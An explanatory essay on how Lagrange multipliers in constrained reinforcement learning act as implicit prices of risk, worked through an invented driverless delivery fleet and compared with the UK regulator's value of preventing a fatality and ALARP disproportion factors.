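# Lagrange multipliers in constrained reinforcement learning as implicit prices of risk

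## The question and the ideas it needs

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent to do a task well while keeping some measured harm under a limit. The agent learns by trial and error, earning reward for doing the task and incurring a separate cost when something unsafe happens. Training searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward without pushing the expected total cost over the limit. The usual training procedure also produces a number, the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how much reward one unit of cost cancels out.

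British safety regulation uses a number that looks similar, a sum of money that stands for one death. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, expects companies to weigh the danger of their work against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, HSE likens this to comparing apples and pears, because risk and sacrifice usually come in different units. In hard cases HSE converts both into money, which requires a monetary value for a death.

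So the multiplier trades reward against danger, and the regulator's price trades money against deaths. It is unclear whether the multiplier from a trained delivery robot, for example, shows what the robot's maker thinks a life is worth, partly because the two numbers come about in opposite ways. The regulator starts with a price and works out how much safety a company has to buy, whereas the robot's developer starts with an amount of safety and gets a price from the training.

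OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer fixes the fine before training, and if trips pay well enough, the agent may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer instead fixes an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate. OpenAI's summary is that "we pick outcomes" and let algorithms find the trade-offs. Since nobody picks the fine, it is far from obvious that it can count as somebody's price for a collision.

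### Policies, rewards and a budget for harm

At each step the agent is in some state (for a vehicle, its position, speed and other sensor readings) and takes an action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a single number that scores how well the task is going. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The same policy can produce different returns on different runs, so training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

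A second stream of numbers, the cost signal, counts unsafe events or measures their expected harm. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes it as analogous to the reward, and costs, like rewards, add up over time to an expected total. The developer wants the expected return to be as high as possible but only needs the expected total cost to stay at or below a budget, written d.

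A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the mathematical package that holds all of this together: the states, the actions, the probabilities with which one state follows another, the reward, the cost signal and the budget. The basic reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The problem that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) review in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* comes down, for a single budget, to one line:

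$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here r and c are the reward and the cost for taking action a in state s at step t. Researchers still start from this formulation. For example, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same set-up, including the symbol d.

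The budget limits an expected total, so an agent can meet it and still kill someone in a particular episode. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with limits that must hold at every step, such as a cap on the torque in a robot's joints, where one breach can ruin the hardware. A budget on an expected total matches a regulator's figures better, because those also concern expected deaths.

The developer also sets the budget, and training does not change it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei call it "a human-selected hyperparameter" in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym. They prefer a budget to a fixed penalty because nobody can check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may fail to learn anything.

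They also consider the objection that a constraint may only move the problem, since somebody has to design the cost signal and a mistake in the design can still produce an unsafe agent. They reply that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s should make the "don't"s easier to learn and reuse, because a cost signal for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. This answers only part of the objection, since the separation doesn't help with a harm that the cost signal fails to count.

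### The multiplier and ALARP in brief

The multiplier λ is the non-negative weight on the safety cost. Training scores the agent on reward minus λ times cost and adjusts λ along the way. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), λ grows when the policy exceeds the budget, which strengthens the penalty for unsafe behaviour. The value of λ at the exact optimum is λ*. In optimisation theory, duality relates λ* to the budget.

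In the story of the self-driving car, λ is the fine. Kushwaha and colleagues say it can be interpreted as the "price" of violating a constraint, and the quotation marks are theirs. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes "conversion factors" that merge several rewards into one. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for constraints over fixed penalties. They warn that a penalty coefficient "has no meaning on its own", because it only weighs one quantity against others that may have different units. The same is true of a multiplier, so a λ of 40 is uninformative until one knows what a point of reward and a unit of cost stand for.

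ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is the UK duty to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The duty falls on the duty-holder, the organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk. When the comparison needs figures, it uses a value of preventing a fatality (an official sum for the benefit of one fewer expected death) and a disproportion factor (the multiple of the benefit that the cost must exceed before the duty-holder may refuse to reduce the risk further).

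### An invented delivery fleet

The example and figures in this table are invented. A company can run its fleet of driverless delivery vehicles in four modes. The faster modes bring in more profit and cause more deaths.

| Mode | Yearly profit | Expected deaths a year | Profit given up against the mode above | Expected deaths avoided against the mode above | Cost per expected death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
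| Fast | £10.0m | 0.50 | – | – | – |
| Medium | £9.1m | 0.20 | £0.9m | 0.30 | £3m |
| Slow | £7.9m | 0.10 | £1.2m | 0.10 | £12m |
| Crawl | £2.9m | 0.05 | £5.0m | 0.05 | £100m |

An expected 0.20 deaths a year means one death every five years on average. The last column is the profit given up divided by the expected deaths avoided, so the step from Fast to Medium costs £0.9m / 0.30, or £3m per expected death avoided. Each further step avoids fewer deaths and gives up more profit. In the step to Crawl, the company would give up more than half of its remaining profit to avoid one death in twenty years.

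In CMDP terms, the policy is the choice of mode, the reward is profit in pounds and the cost signal counts deaths. The example covers a single year, so it needs no discounting. It is much tidier than anything a real developer has to work with. In Safety Gym, the agent incurs a cost when it runs into clutter, and nobody has a rate for converting those collisions into deaths.

The company may also mix modes. If it runs Medium on half of its days and Slow on the other half, profit averages £8.5m and deaths average 0.15. If the budget is 0.15 deaths, the best single mode it can use is Slow, which earns £7.9m, so mixing is worth £0.6m a year. Learning agents can gain in the same way by choosing some actions at random, which can use up a budget exactly where a fixed choice would exceed it or leave part of it unused. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* reports a result from Altman's book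 that, with a finite number of states and a single budget, there is always a best policy that randomises in at most one state.

The same post concedes that it is hard to get people to accept randomising. If a car's actions are chosen at random, people will ask who is accountable for the result. The delivery company can avoid most of that trouble by using a calendar to make its choices instead of making them at random.

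The return-cost frontier shows the highest expected profit at each level of expected deaths. For this fleet, it is three straight segments joining the four modes in order, and the last column gives their slopes. Mixtures of modes that are not neighbours fall below the frontier. An even mix of Fast and Crawl earns £6.45m at 0.275 expected deaths, while a mix of Fast and Medium with the same expected deaths earns about £9.3m.

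A budget is binding if it changes the best policy, and slack if the best policy would have met it anyway. A budget of 0.60 is slack for this company, because Fast already causes fewer deaths than that. A budget of 0.15 is binding. A budget of 0.04 cannot be met, since even Crawl exceeds it.

### Three senses of "price"

The price of risk is the money given up per expected death avoided at the margin, meaning for the next small reduction in risk from the current level. Averages can mislead. Going from Fast to Slow costs £2.1m and avoids 0.40 expected deaths, which averages £5.25m per death, but no step in the table costs £5.25m per death. The first part of the change costs less than that per death avoided, and the second part costs more than twice as much.

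Even with the definition settled, people may mean different things by a price of risk. Some mean a marginal rate of exchange, which is a fact about the available options whether or not anyone has worked it out. For example, a company that operates at 0.15 expected deaths could gain or give up profit at £12m per expected death, because that is the slope of the frontier at that point. The directors may have chosen 0.15 because a competitor did. An analyst who later works out the £12m has found an implied price, which follows from a limit or decision but which the decision-maker never stated.

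A price can also be a rate that someone has stated. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends that departments make more use of evidence-based values of preventing a fatality, in the hope of making decisions more consistent and transparent. Someone who states a rate may not act on it. If the delivery company announced that it would spend up to £5m to avoid an expected death and then ran the fleet in Slow, it would contradict its announcement, because the last step it took cost £12m per expected death avoided.

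In the most demanding sense, a price of risk is a rate that someone has reasons for and answers for. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. ALARP puts duty-holders in roughly the actor's position. Under Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the accused must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

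A figure alone does not discharge that burden, because HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument for an ALARP decision. HSE also has no algorithm for deciding when disproportion is gross. A duty-holder does not always need a figure, since HSE accepts that many such comparisons rest on common sense and professional judgement. A company can therefore answer for a decision without having stated a price, and stating one does not guarantee that anyone is prepared to defend it.

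The distinction bears on an argument that Ramirez and colleagues make for constraints. Others can check and contest a stated limit because it is a claim about the model that is either true or false, whereas a developer who lowers a penalty coefficient can pass the change off as routine tuning. This is a good reason to state the limit, but stating it does not disclose the price it implies. Suppose the directors of the delivery company publish a limit of 0.15 expected deaths a year, later tighten it to 0.08 after some bad press, and answer publicly for both. They will certainly notice that profit falls from £8.5m to £5.9m, but they may well not notice that the marginal price of avoiding a death rises from £12m to £100m. Dividing the lost profit by the deaths avoided would not reveal the marginal price, because that gives an average of about £37m.

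## How a risk budget produces a multiplier

The £12m and £100m in the fleet example are slopes calculated from a table of four modes. The developer of a learning agent has no such table, because the agent could follow a vast number of policies and nobody knows in advance what each would earn or how much harm it would do. The Lagrangian method finds the slope without a table by replacing the limit on expected harm with a charge on each unit of harm, then searching for the charge at which the agent's expected harm meets the limit.

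### From a limit to a charge

For a single budget d, the Lagrangian is the expected return minus λ times the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the budget:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The budget enters the Lagrangian only through the term λd, which is the same for every policy. For a fixed λ, finding the best policy is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc at each step, as Kushwaha and colleagues show. This reward subtracts λ for every unit of cost, including the units that the budget allows.

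The method nests one optimisation inside another. The inner one takes λ as given and finds the policy with the highest Lagrangian, and the outer one finds the λ that makes this highest value as low as possible:

$$g(\lambda)=\max_{\pi}\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda),\qquad \lambda^*=\arg\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,g(\lambda)$$

The outer problem minimises g(λ), even though the aim is a high return, because g(λ) is an upper bound on the best return available within the budget for every λ. This holds because the bracket in the Lagrangian is zero or negative for any policy that keeps within the budget, so the policy's Lagrangian is at least as high as its return. The outer minimisation finds the lowest value of g(λ). The difference between that value and the best return within the budget is the duality gap, and strong duality holds when the gap is zero.

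The table below gives the Lagrangian of each fleet mode, in millions of pounds, for a budget of 0.15 expected deaths a year. The charge λ is in millions of pounds per expected death.

| λ | Fast | Medium | Slow | Crawl | Ceiling g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 9.10 | 7.90 | 2.90 | 10.00 |
| 3 | 8.95 | 8.95 | 8.05 | 3.20 | 8.95 |
| 6 | 7.90 | 8.80 | 8.20 | 3.50 | 8.80 |
| 12 | 5.80 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 4.10 | 8.50 |
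| 20 | 3.00 | 8.10 | 8.90 | 4.90 | 8.90 |
| 100 | −25.00 | 4.10 | 12.90 | 12.90 | 12.90 |

With no charge, Fast is the best choice, but it causes more than three times the permitted deaths. At a charge of £20m, Slow is the best choice and a third of the budget goes unused. The ceiling reaches its lowest value, £8.5m, at a charge of £12m, where Medium and Slow tie. An even mix of those two modes earns exactly £8.5m, so there is no gap between the ceiling and the achievable profit.

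The minimisation only settles on a figure like £12m because the policy changes with λ. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the policy stays fixed, the best multiplier is zero while the policy's cost is under the budget and the highest permitted value once the cost goes over. Such a multiplier would show whether the policy had broken the limit, but not what compliance costs.

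### Why λ* is a slope

Let F(d) be the best expected return within budget d. As d rises, F follows the return-cost frontier upwards and then runs flat once the budget stops binding. The sensitivity result is that, wherever F has a single slope,

$$\lambda^*=F'(d)$$

*CLAUSE* (2025) states this for constrained Markov decision processes "under standard regularity". It applies this to a question-answering system with separate budgets for tokens, interaction steps and graph edits, each with its own multiplier.

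The proof is short if the duality gap is zero. In that case g(λ*) equals F(d), and since g is a maximum over policies, every policy π satisfies

$$J_r(\pi)\le F(d)+\lambda^*\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

Now take some other budget d′ and the best policy for it. Its return is F(d′) and its cost is at most d′, so

$$F(d')\le F(d)+\lambda^*(d'-d)$$

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ* that touches the curve at d and never falls below it. If the curve is smooth at d, the tangent is the only such line, so λ* is the slope of the curve at d.

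The same inequality gives complementary slackness, the rule that λ* is zero unless the best policy uses the whole budget. Put the best policy π* for budget d into the first inequality. Its return is F(d), so λ*(J_c(π*) − d) cannot be negative. It cannot be positive either, because λ* is at least zero and π* keeps within the budget. Therefore

$$\lambda^*\big(J_c(\pi^*)-d\big)=0$$

If the best policy leaves part of the budget unused, the bracket is negative and λ* has to be zero.

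The multiplier is a slope, so it is accurate only for small changes in the bound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of minimizing x² subject to x ≥ 1, where the multiplier is 2. Lowering the bound to 0.9 reduces the minimum by 0.19, close to the 0.20 that the multiplier implies. Lowering it to 0.5 reduces the minimum by 0.75, while the multiplier implies a reduction of 1.

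The line never falls below the curve, so the multiplier can overstate the gain from a looser budget and understate the cost of a tighter one, but never the reverse. At a budget of 0.15, the delivery company's multiplier of £12m implies that loosening to 0.30 would gain £1.8m a year, but the actual gain is £0.9m. It also implies that tightening to 0.06 would cost about £1.1m, but the actual cost is £4.6m. A director who used the current multiplier to plan that stricter limit would underestimate its cost by a factor of four.

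### The fleet at five budgets

| Budget (expected deaths a year) | Best plan | Profit | λ* per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Fast every day | £10.0m | £0 |
| 0.30 | One third Fast, two thirds Medium | £9.4m | £3m |
| 0.20 | Medium every day | £9.1m | Anything from £3m to £12m |
| 0.15 | Half Medium, half Slow | £8.5m | £12m |
| 0.06 | One fifth Slow, four fifths Crawl | £3.9m | £100m |

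At 0.60 the budget is slack, so a slightly larger budget would earn the company nothing and the multiplier is zero, although the fleet still kills someone every two years on average. The multiplier would be zero whether or not the company put any value on those deaths.

The frontier has a corner at a budget of 0.20. Loosening the budget by 0.01 would gain the company £30,000 a year, because it could run Fast on a few days, while tightening it by 0.01 would lose £120,000 a year. Any line through the corner with a slope between £3m and £12m never falls below the frontier, so every λ in that range minimises g(λ). Two developers with identical fleets and budgets could therefore correctly report different multipliers, such as £4m and £11m.

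With finitely many states and actions, the frontier consists of straight segments, and the policies at its corners need no randomising. A round-number budget will probably miss the corners, but one chosen to match an existing fleet's current risk may land exactly on a corner, for example if a company that already runs Medium promises to be no more dangerous than it is today.

On a straight segment the reverse difficulty arises, because one multiplier, £12m per expected death, fits every budget between 0.10 and 0.20. Suppose head office told its fleet manager to charge £12m for each expected death but set no limit. Because Medium and Slow both score £6.7m after the charge, the manager could run Medium every day and cause 0.20 expected deaths, or run Slow and cause 0.10.

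*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme case. An agent moves between three places and must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them and as much as possible in the other. At the optimal multipliers, which are both 1, the agent earns the same in all three places, so every policy ties, including ones that ignore the requirements. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that ties must be common, because a constrained problem often needs a randomised policy, whereas a problem with fixed multipliers always has a best policy that doesn't randomise. So even an exact λ* may not be enough to produce the behaviour the budget requires.

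### Why the gap closes without concavity

The slope result depends on a zero duality gap. Standard optimisation theory guarantees this for concave problems, where the average of two solutions has a value at least as high as the average of their values. In reinforcement learning, the expected return isn't concave in the policy. Suppose a robot earns 1 for turning left at two junctions in a row, and reaches the second only by turning left at the first. Always turning left earns 1, and always turning right earns 0. Averaging the action probabilities of these two policies gives a policy that turns left half the time at each junction. It earns 1/4 on average, less than the 1/2 midway between the two original returns.

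Averaging how often the two policies take each action in each state removes the problem. Half of the runs then turn left at the first junction. Every run that reaches the second junction turns left again, because the policy that turns right never gets there. A robot that reproduces these frequencies earns 1/2.

This suggests describing a policy by its state-action frequencies. Let x(s,a) be the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s, scaled so that all the shares add up to 1. Returns and costs are then plain weighted sums, and the constrained problem becomes a linear programme:

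$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}p(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s$$

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and p gives the probability of moving from one state to the next. The last line requires the time spent in a state to equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. Dividing x(s,a) by the total for state s turns a solution back into a policy. Kushwaha and colleagues leave out the factor 1/(1−γ), so the budget d has to be rescaled to match. With γ at 0.99, leaving d unchanged would loosen the limit a hundredfold.

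De Cooman and Suykens (2024) set up a programme of this kind in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* and note that linear programmes have no duality gap. With finitely many states and actions, the constrained problem therefore has no duality gap as long as some policy can meet the budget, and λ* is the multiplier on the cost constraint.

Robots and vehicles have continuous states and actions, so they need a more general argument, which Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) give in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded, that the agent may choose any policy, including randomised ones, and that at least one policy satisfies every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition). They take the best policies for two different budgets and average their frequencies. The set of achievable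 frequencies is convex, so some policy has exactly these average frequencies, and its return and cost are the averages of the original two. The frontier therefore never falls below a straight line joining two of its points, and a standard theorem then implies that the duality gap is zero.

Because the frontier is concave, λ* can stay the same or rise as the budget tightens, but it can never fall. This also explains the order of the fleet's multipliers. The frontier is concave because policies can be mixed. The delivery company mixes its four modes by scheduling them at different times, and policies in general can be mixed by averaging their state-action frequencies.

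Unless some policy undershoots the budget, the multiplier has no upper limit. If the budget is 0.05, Crawl meets it exactly and no policy has lower risk, so every λ from £100m upwards is optimal. At 0.04, which no policy can meet, g(λ) falls without limit as λ grows. If some policy has return J and undershoots the budget by a margin ζ, then λ* is at most (F(d) − J)/ζ. At a budget of 0.15, this bound is £56m using Crawl and £12m using Slow, and £12m is the exact value of λ*. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar bound, 2/(ζ(1−γ)), for rewards between 0 and 1. A developer who can barely satisfy the budget may therefore face a very large multiplier.

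### Restricted policies and uncertain models

In practice the agent cannot choose any policy at all. It chooses among those that a neural network can represent, and the gap may reopen. Paternain and colleagues bound the damage. If the network can match every policy to within a distance ε in each state, the dual value falls short of the true optimum by at most

$$\big(B_0+\lambda_\varepsilon^* B\big)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

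where B₀ and B bound the size of the reward and the cost, and λ*_ε is the multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. They conclude that there is "almost no price to pay" for using a network. That depends on the other terms. With γ at 0.99, the bound is a hundred times ε before the multiplier enters, and it grows with the multiplier, so the guarantee is weakest where safety is most expensive. They also concede that most networks in use fall short of the assumption, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance.

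In their experiment, a simulated agent has to reach a goal by one of two bridges and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they solved the inner problem exactly. When they made the agent treat blocks of neighbouring squares as a single state, the gap grew with the size of the blocks, and with very large blocks the agent never learned a successful route.

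If the fleet company must pick one mode and keep to it, λ* no longer measures what a slightly looser limit is worth. With a budget of 0.15, the company runs Slow and earns £7.9m. The ceilings in the earlier table don't change, because they were calculated from single modes. The lowest is still £8.5m, at a λ of £12m, which is £0.6m more than the company earns. Loosening the budget to 0.19 would gain the company nothing, but loosening it to 0.20 would raise profit by £1.2m. The £12m is the average gain per unit of risk between Slow and the mode that becomes available at 0.20.

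A gap can also open when the developer does not trust the model of the world. In robust versions of the problem, the developer maximizes the worst-case return, subject to a limit that must also hold in the worst case. Wang and colleagues found that the frequencies in this setting need not form a convex set, and the usual proof depends on that convexity. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) attributes this difficulty to different policies having different worst cases.

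*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two states. The agent earns reward in one state and must collect a minimum amount of a second quantity in the other, but it does not know how reliably its actions move it between them. The worst case for the reward is that it moves often, while the worst case for the requirement is that it moves rarely. These cannot both be true, but the robust problem applies each worst case separately.

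Their formulas show the effect on the multiplier when the chance that an attempt to move fails can lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75 and γ is 0.5. With the requirement set at 1/9, half of what the agent can guarantee, the best worst-case return is 1.70, while the lowest ceiling is about 1.73. The frontier now dips below the straight line between its endpoints. The multiplier is about 2.45 for every requirement strictly between zero and the maximum, while the true marginal loss of reward falls from 3 to about 2 over the same range. Ma and colleagues mention a proof that strong duality returns under a different policy space, so the failure depends on which policies the developer allows.

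### What "price" means here

Recent surveys and textbooks routinely interpret λ in economic terms. Kushwaha and colleagues call it the "price" of violating a constraint and add that a high value at the optimum means the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce the constrained cost. The economics survey uses the term "shadow price", which is the rate at which the best attainable value improves as a constraint is loosened. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) uses the same term and gives the example of a power limit, where the multiplier estimates the saving from one more kilowatt.

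A policy that exceeds the risk budget is never a solution, so "shadow price" describes the multiplier better than "price of violating the constraint," which suggests that the agent can exceed its budget by paying a fee.

For a given model, reward, cost signal and budget d, raising the budget by a small amount δ raises the best expected return by about λ*δ. This assumes that the agent can choose among all policies and that the frontier has no corner at d. The result applies to the optimal multiplier λ*, and the λ left at the end of a training run may be different. *CLAUSE* proves its result for the optimal multipliers but then gives a "practical reading" of multipliers in general.

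The multiplier is measured in reward per unit of discounted cost. With γ at 0.99, a harm 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same harm now. In the fleet example, λ* is in pounds per expected death only because the reward is profit, the cost signal counts deaths and there is no discounting.

Nothing in the derivation depends on how bad a death is. If the last column of harms in the fleet's records had counted broken wing mirrors instead of deaths, with the same figures, a budget of 0.15 broken mirrors a year would give a multiplier of £12m per mirror. If delivery fees rose until every mode made twice the profit, the multiplier at 0.15 would double to £24m per death, although the vehicles, the streets and the people at risk were the same.

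## How a regulator arrives at a price for preventing a death

Unlike the multiplier, the UK's official price is based on what the people at risk would pay to be slightly safer. The government estimates this amount and converts it into a value of preventing a fatality (VPF), which the safety regulator multiplies by a disproportion factor (DF).

### From small payments to a value per death

In his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, the economist Thomas Schelling asked what people would pay for a small reduction in a risk that many of them share. Nobody knows who would otherwise die, so each person is buying a little safety. Asking what people would pay to avoid certain death is less useful, since most would give everything they had.

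Suppose each of 100,000 people has a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard next year, so on average one will die. If each would pay £20 to remove the hazard, together they would pay £2m to prevent one expected death, so the VPF is £2m. Dividing one person's £20 by the 1-in-100,000 risk gives the same figure. For scale, the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) gives 24 road deaths per million people in 2024, so a reduction of 1 in 100,000 would remove about two-fifths of the average person's yearly risk of dying on the road.

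The £2m figure is a rate for small changes in risk. Someone who would pay £20 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death would not necessarily pay £1m to remove a 1-in-2 risk, and few people could afford to.

A simple model shows what the rate depends on. A person has wealth w, which gives them satisfaction u(w) while they are alive and none after death, and they die this year with probability p. The most they would pay, m, to reduce that probability by δ satisfies

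$$(1-p+\delta)\,u(w-m)=(1-p)\,u(w)$$

and for a small δ this gives

$$\frac{m}{\delta}\approx\frac{u(w)}{(1-p)\,u'(w)}$$

where u′(w) is the extra satisfaction from one more pound. Richer people have more to lose by dying and miss a pound less, so they pay more for the same safety. If u(w) is the square root of wealth, the rate is proportional to wealth, and someone twice as rich would pay twice as much.

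The government uses one common value of a prevented fatality (VPF) for everyone and raises it every year in line with inflation and real income growth, according to a Treasury answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*. A safer junction in a poor town therefore gets the same credit per death prevented as one in a rich town, even though residents of the rich town would probably pay more for it.

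The VPF depends on which average is used. If 99,000 of the 100,000 people would pay £10 each and the other 1,000 would pay £1,010 each, the mean is still £20, but the median is £10 and would give a VPF of £1m. The mean is the right choice for finding what the whole group would pay. But here 1% of people account for about half of the total, so a few unusual survey answers could change the VPF a lot.

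### The surveys and the official figure

The British figure relies on surveys because there is no market for small reductions in the risk of a road death. The best-known survey, which Carthy, Chilton and colleagues published in 1999, used two steps so that people did not have to put a price directly on a tiny probability. The researchers first asked what people would pay for a quick and complete cure for a non-fatal injury, and what compensation would make up for suffering it. They then asked what risk of death people would accept in a treatment that would otherwise restore them to full health.

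Dividing the value someone places on avoiding an injury by the highest risk of death they would accept to be rid of it gives a value for preventing a death. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone values avoiding the injury at £10,000 and would accept at most a 1-in-200 risk of death. For that person, death is 200 times as bad as the injury, so the value of preventing it is £2m.

The method has changed little since the 1990s. *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, a report by the transport research company TRL, dates the government's current willingness-to-pay method to 1997 and its method for valuing lost output to 1993.

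The official figure appears in the Department for Transport's *TAG data book*, a set of standard values for appraising transport schemes. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives £2,411,659 for each person killed, which is in 2023 prices despite the title. Transport Scotland has since costed road collisions at 2024 prices, and the value per death has probably risen with the yearly uprating. A minister told Parliament in 2002 (Hansard) that his department used £1.14m, in 2000 prices, for both road and rail.

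The official figure includes more than willingness to pay. According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, its values, which draw partly on the transport figures, include human costs, lost output and medical costs. Transport Scotland gives a similar breakdown for an average fatal collision: about £1.77m for pain, grief and suffering, £0.90m for lost output and £8,840 for medical and ambulance costs. The total exceeds the value of preventing one death because a fatal collision often kills or injures more than one person.

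### Edwards and the disproportion factor

If companies only had to take measures whose benefits exceeded their costs, the VPF would be the regulator's price. The law requires more because of *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it had been reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a coal mine.

Lord Justice Asquith described a computation in which the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner has a defence if the two are grossly disproportionate, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Asquith added that the owner must make this computation before the accident. It therefore depends on the risk the owner faced at the time, and neither the owner nor a victim can rely on the outcome instead.

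The judgment supplies no figures, but HSE turns the test into arithmetic. A company may treat a measure as not worth doing if

$$\frac{C}{B}>DF$$

where C is the cost of the measure and B is the money value of its benefits. If the only benefit is to avoid Δ expected deaths, then B is VPF × Δ, and the test becomes

$$\frac{C}{\Delta}>VPF\times DF$$

The right-hand side is the regulator's price, the sum per expected death avoided up to which a company is expected to pay.

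Lord Justice Tucker said in the same case that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. HSE infers that the DF should rise with the risk, although it concedes that no authoritative case law settles the point. It also sees a higher DF as some protection against errors in estimating costs and benefits, because these estimates are imprecise and an error at a high level of risk can mean more unexpected deaths.

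The best-known values for the DF come from the nuclear industry. HSE reports that its nuclear directorate starts from figures HSE submitted to the 1987 inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. HSE's directorate for hazardous installations uses similar rules of thumb. The last column below applies them to the 2023 value of £2.41m.

| People at risk | DF | Regulator's price per expected death |
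|---|---|---|
| Members of the public, low risk | 2 | £4.8m |
| Workers | Up to 3 | Up to £7.2m |
| Members of the public, high risk | 10 | £24.1m |

HSE has no algorithm for the DF, so a company has to justify its choice for the circumstances, perhaps by citing a factor that others have used for a similar hazard. HSE also believes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, and that judgements of gross disproportion should reflect this. Multiplying the VPF by expected deaths gives the same result in both cases, so only a higher DF for the single accident can reflect the difference. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates railway safety, tells companies that they need not allow for the political reaction to accidents with many deaths, which it regards as a matter for government and regulators.

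### HSE's chemical plant

In an example from HSE's checklist, a process at a chemical plant has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. The plant will run for 25 years, so the chance of an explosion over its lifetime is about 1 in 4,000. The benefit of eliminating the danger is the harm from one explosion multiplied by that chance.

| Harm from one explosion | Number of people | Value per person (2003) | Benefit over 25 years |
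|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

At these values, one explosion would do about £37m of harm, but its low probability reduces the benefit of preventing it to £9,283. HSE says the DF should reflect the severity of such explosions but is unlikely to exceed 10. With a DF of 10, it might be reasonably practicable to spend about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. A company that wanted to use a smaller DF would have to justify it.

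The plant's 20 possible deaths come to 0.005 expected deaths over its lifetime. They account for about £67,000 of the £93,000, or £13.4m per expected death, which is ten times the 2003 value. Using the 2023 value instead would raise the benefit of avoiding deaths from £6,684 to about £12,058, before any change to the values for injuries.

HSE offers this as a coarse screening method that leaves out discounting. Its guidance allows a company to discount future safety benefits by no more than 1.5% a year but requires it to discount future costs by at least 3.5% (both are 2003 figures). HSE explains the gap by assuming that people value safety more as they grow richer. If that value rises by about 2% a year, a 3.5% discount rate has a net effect of 1.5%. For the plant, discounting the benefit at 1.5% would reduce it to about £7,700 and the reasonable spend to about £77,000.

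Uncertainty about the explosion itself matters far more. According to HSE, some inputs to these analyses can be wrong by a factor of three or more. Unless a company has already used the extreme value, a cost that exceeds the limit by less than that factor is not a compelling reason to refuse the measure. If an explosion could be three times as likely as estimated, the plant's owner would have a convincing case only against measures that cost more than about £280,000. In practice, a cautious inspector can therefore apply a price several times the product of the VPF and the DF.

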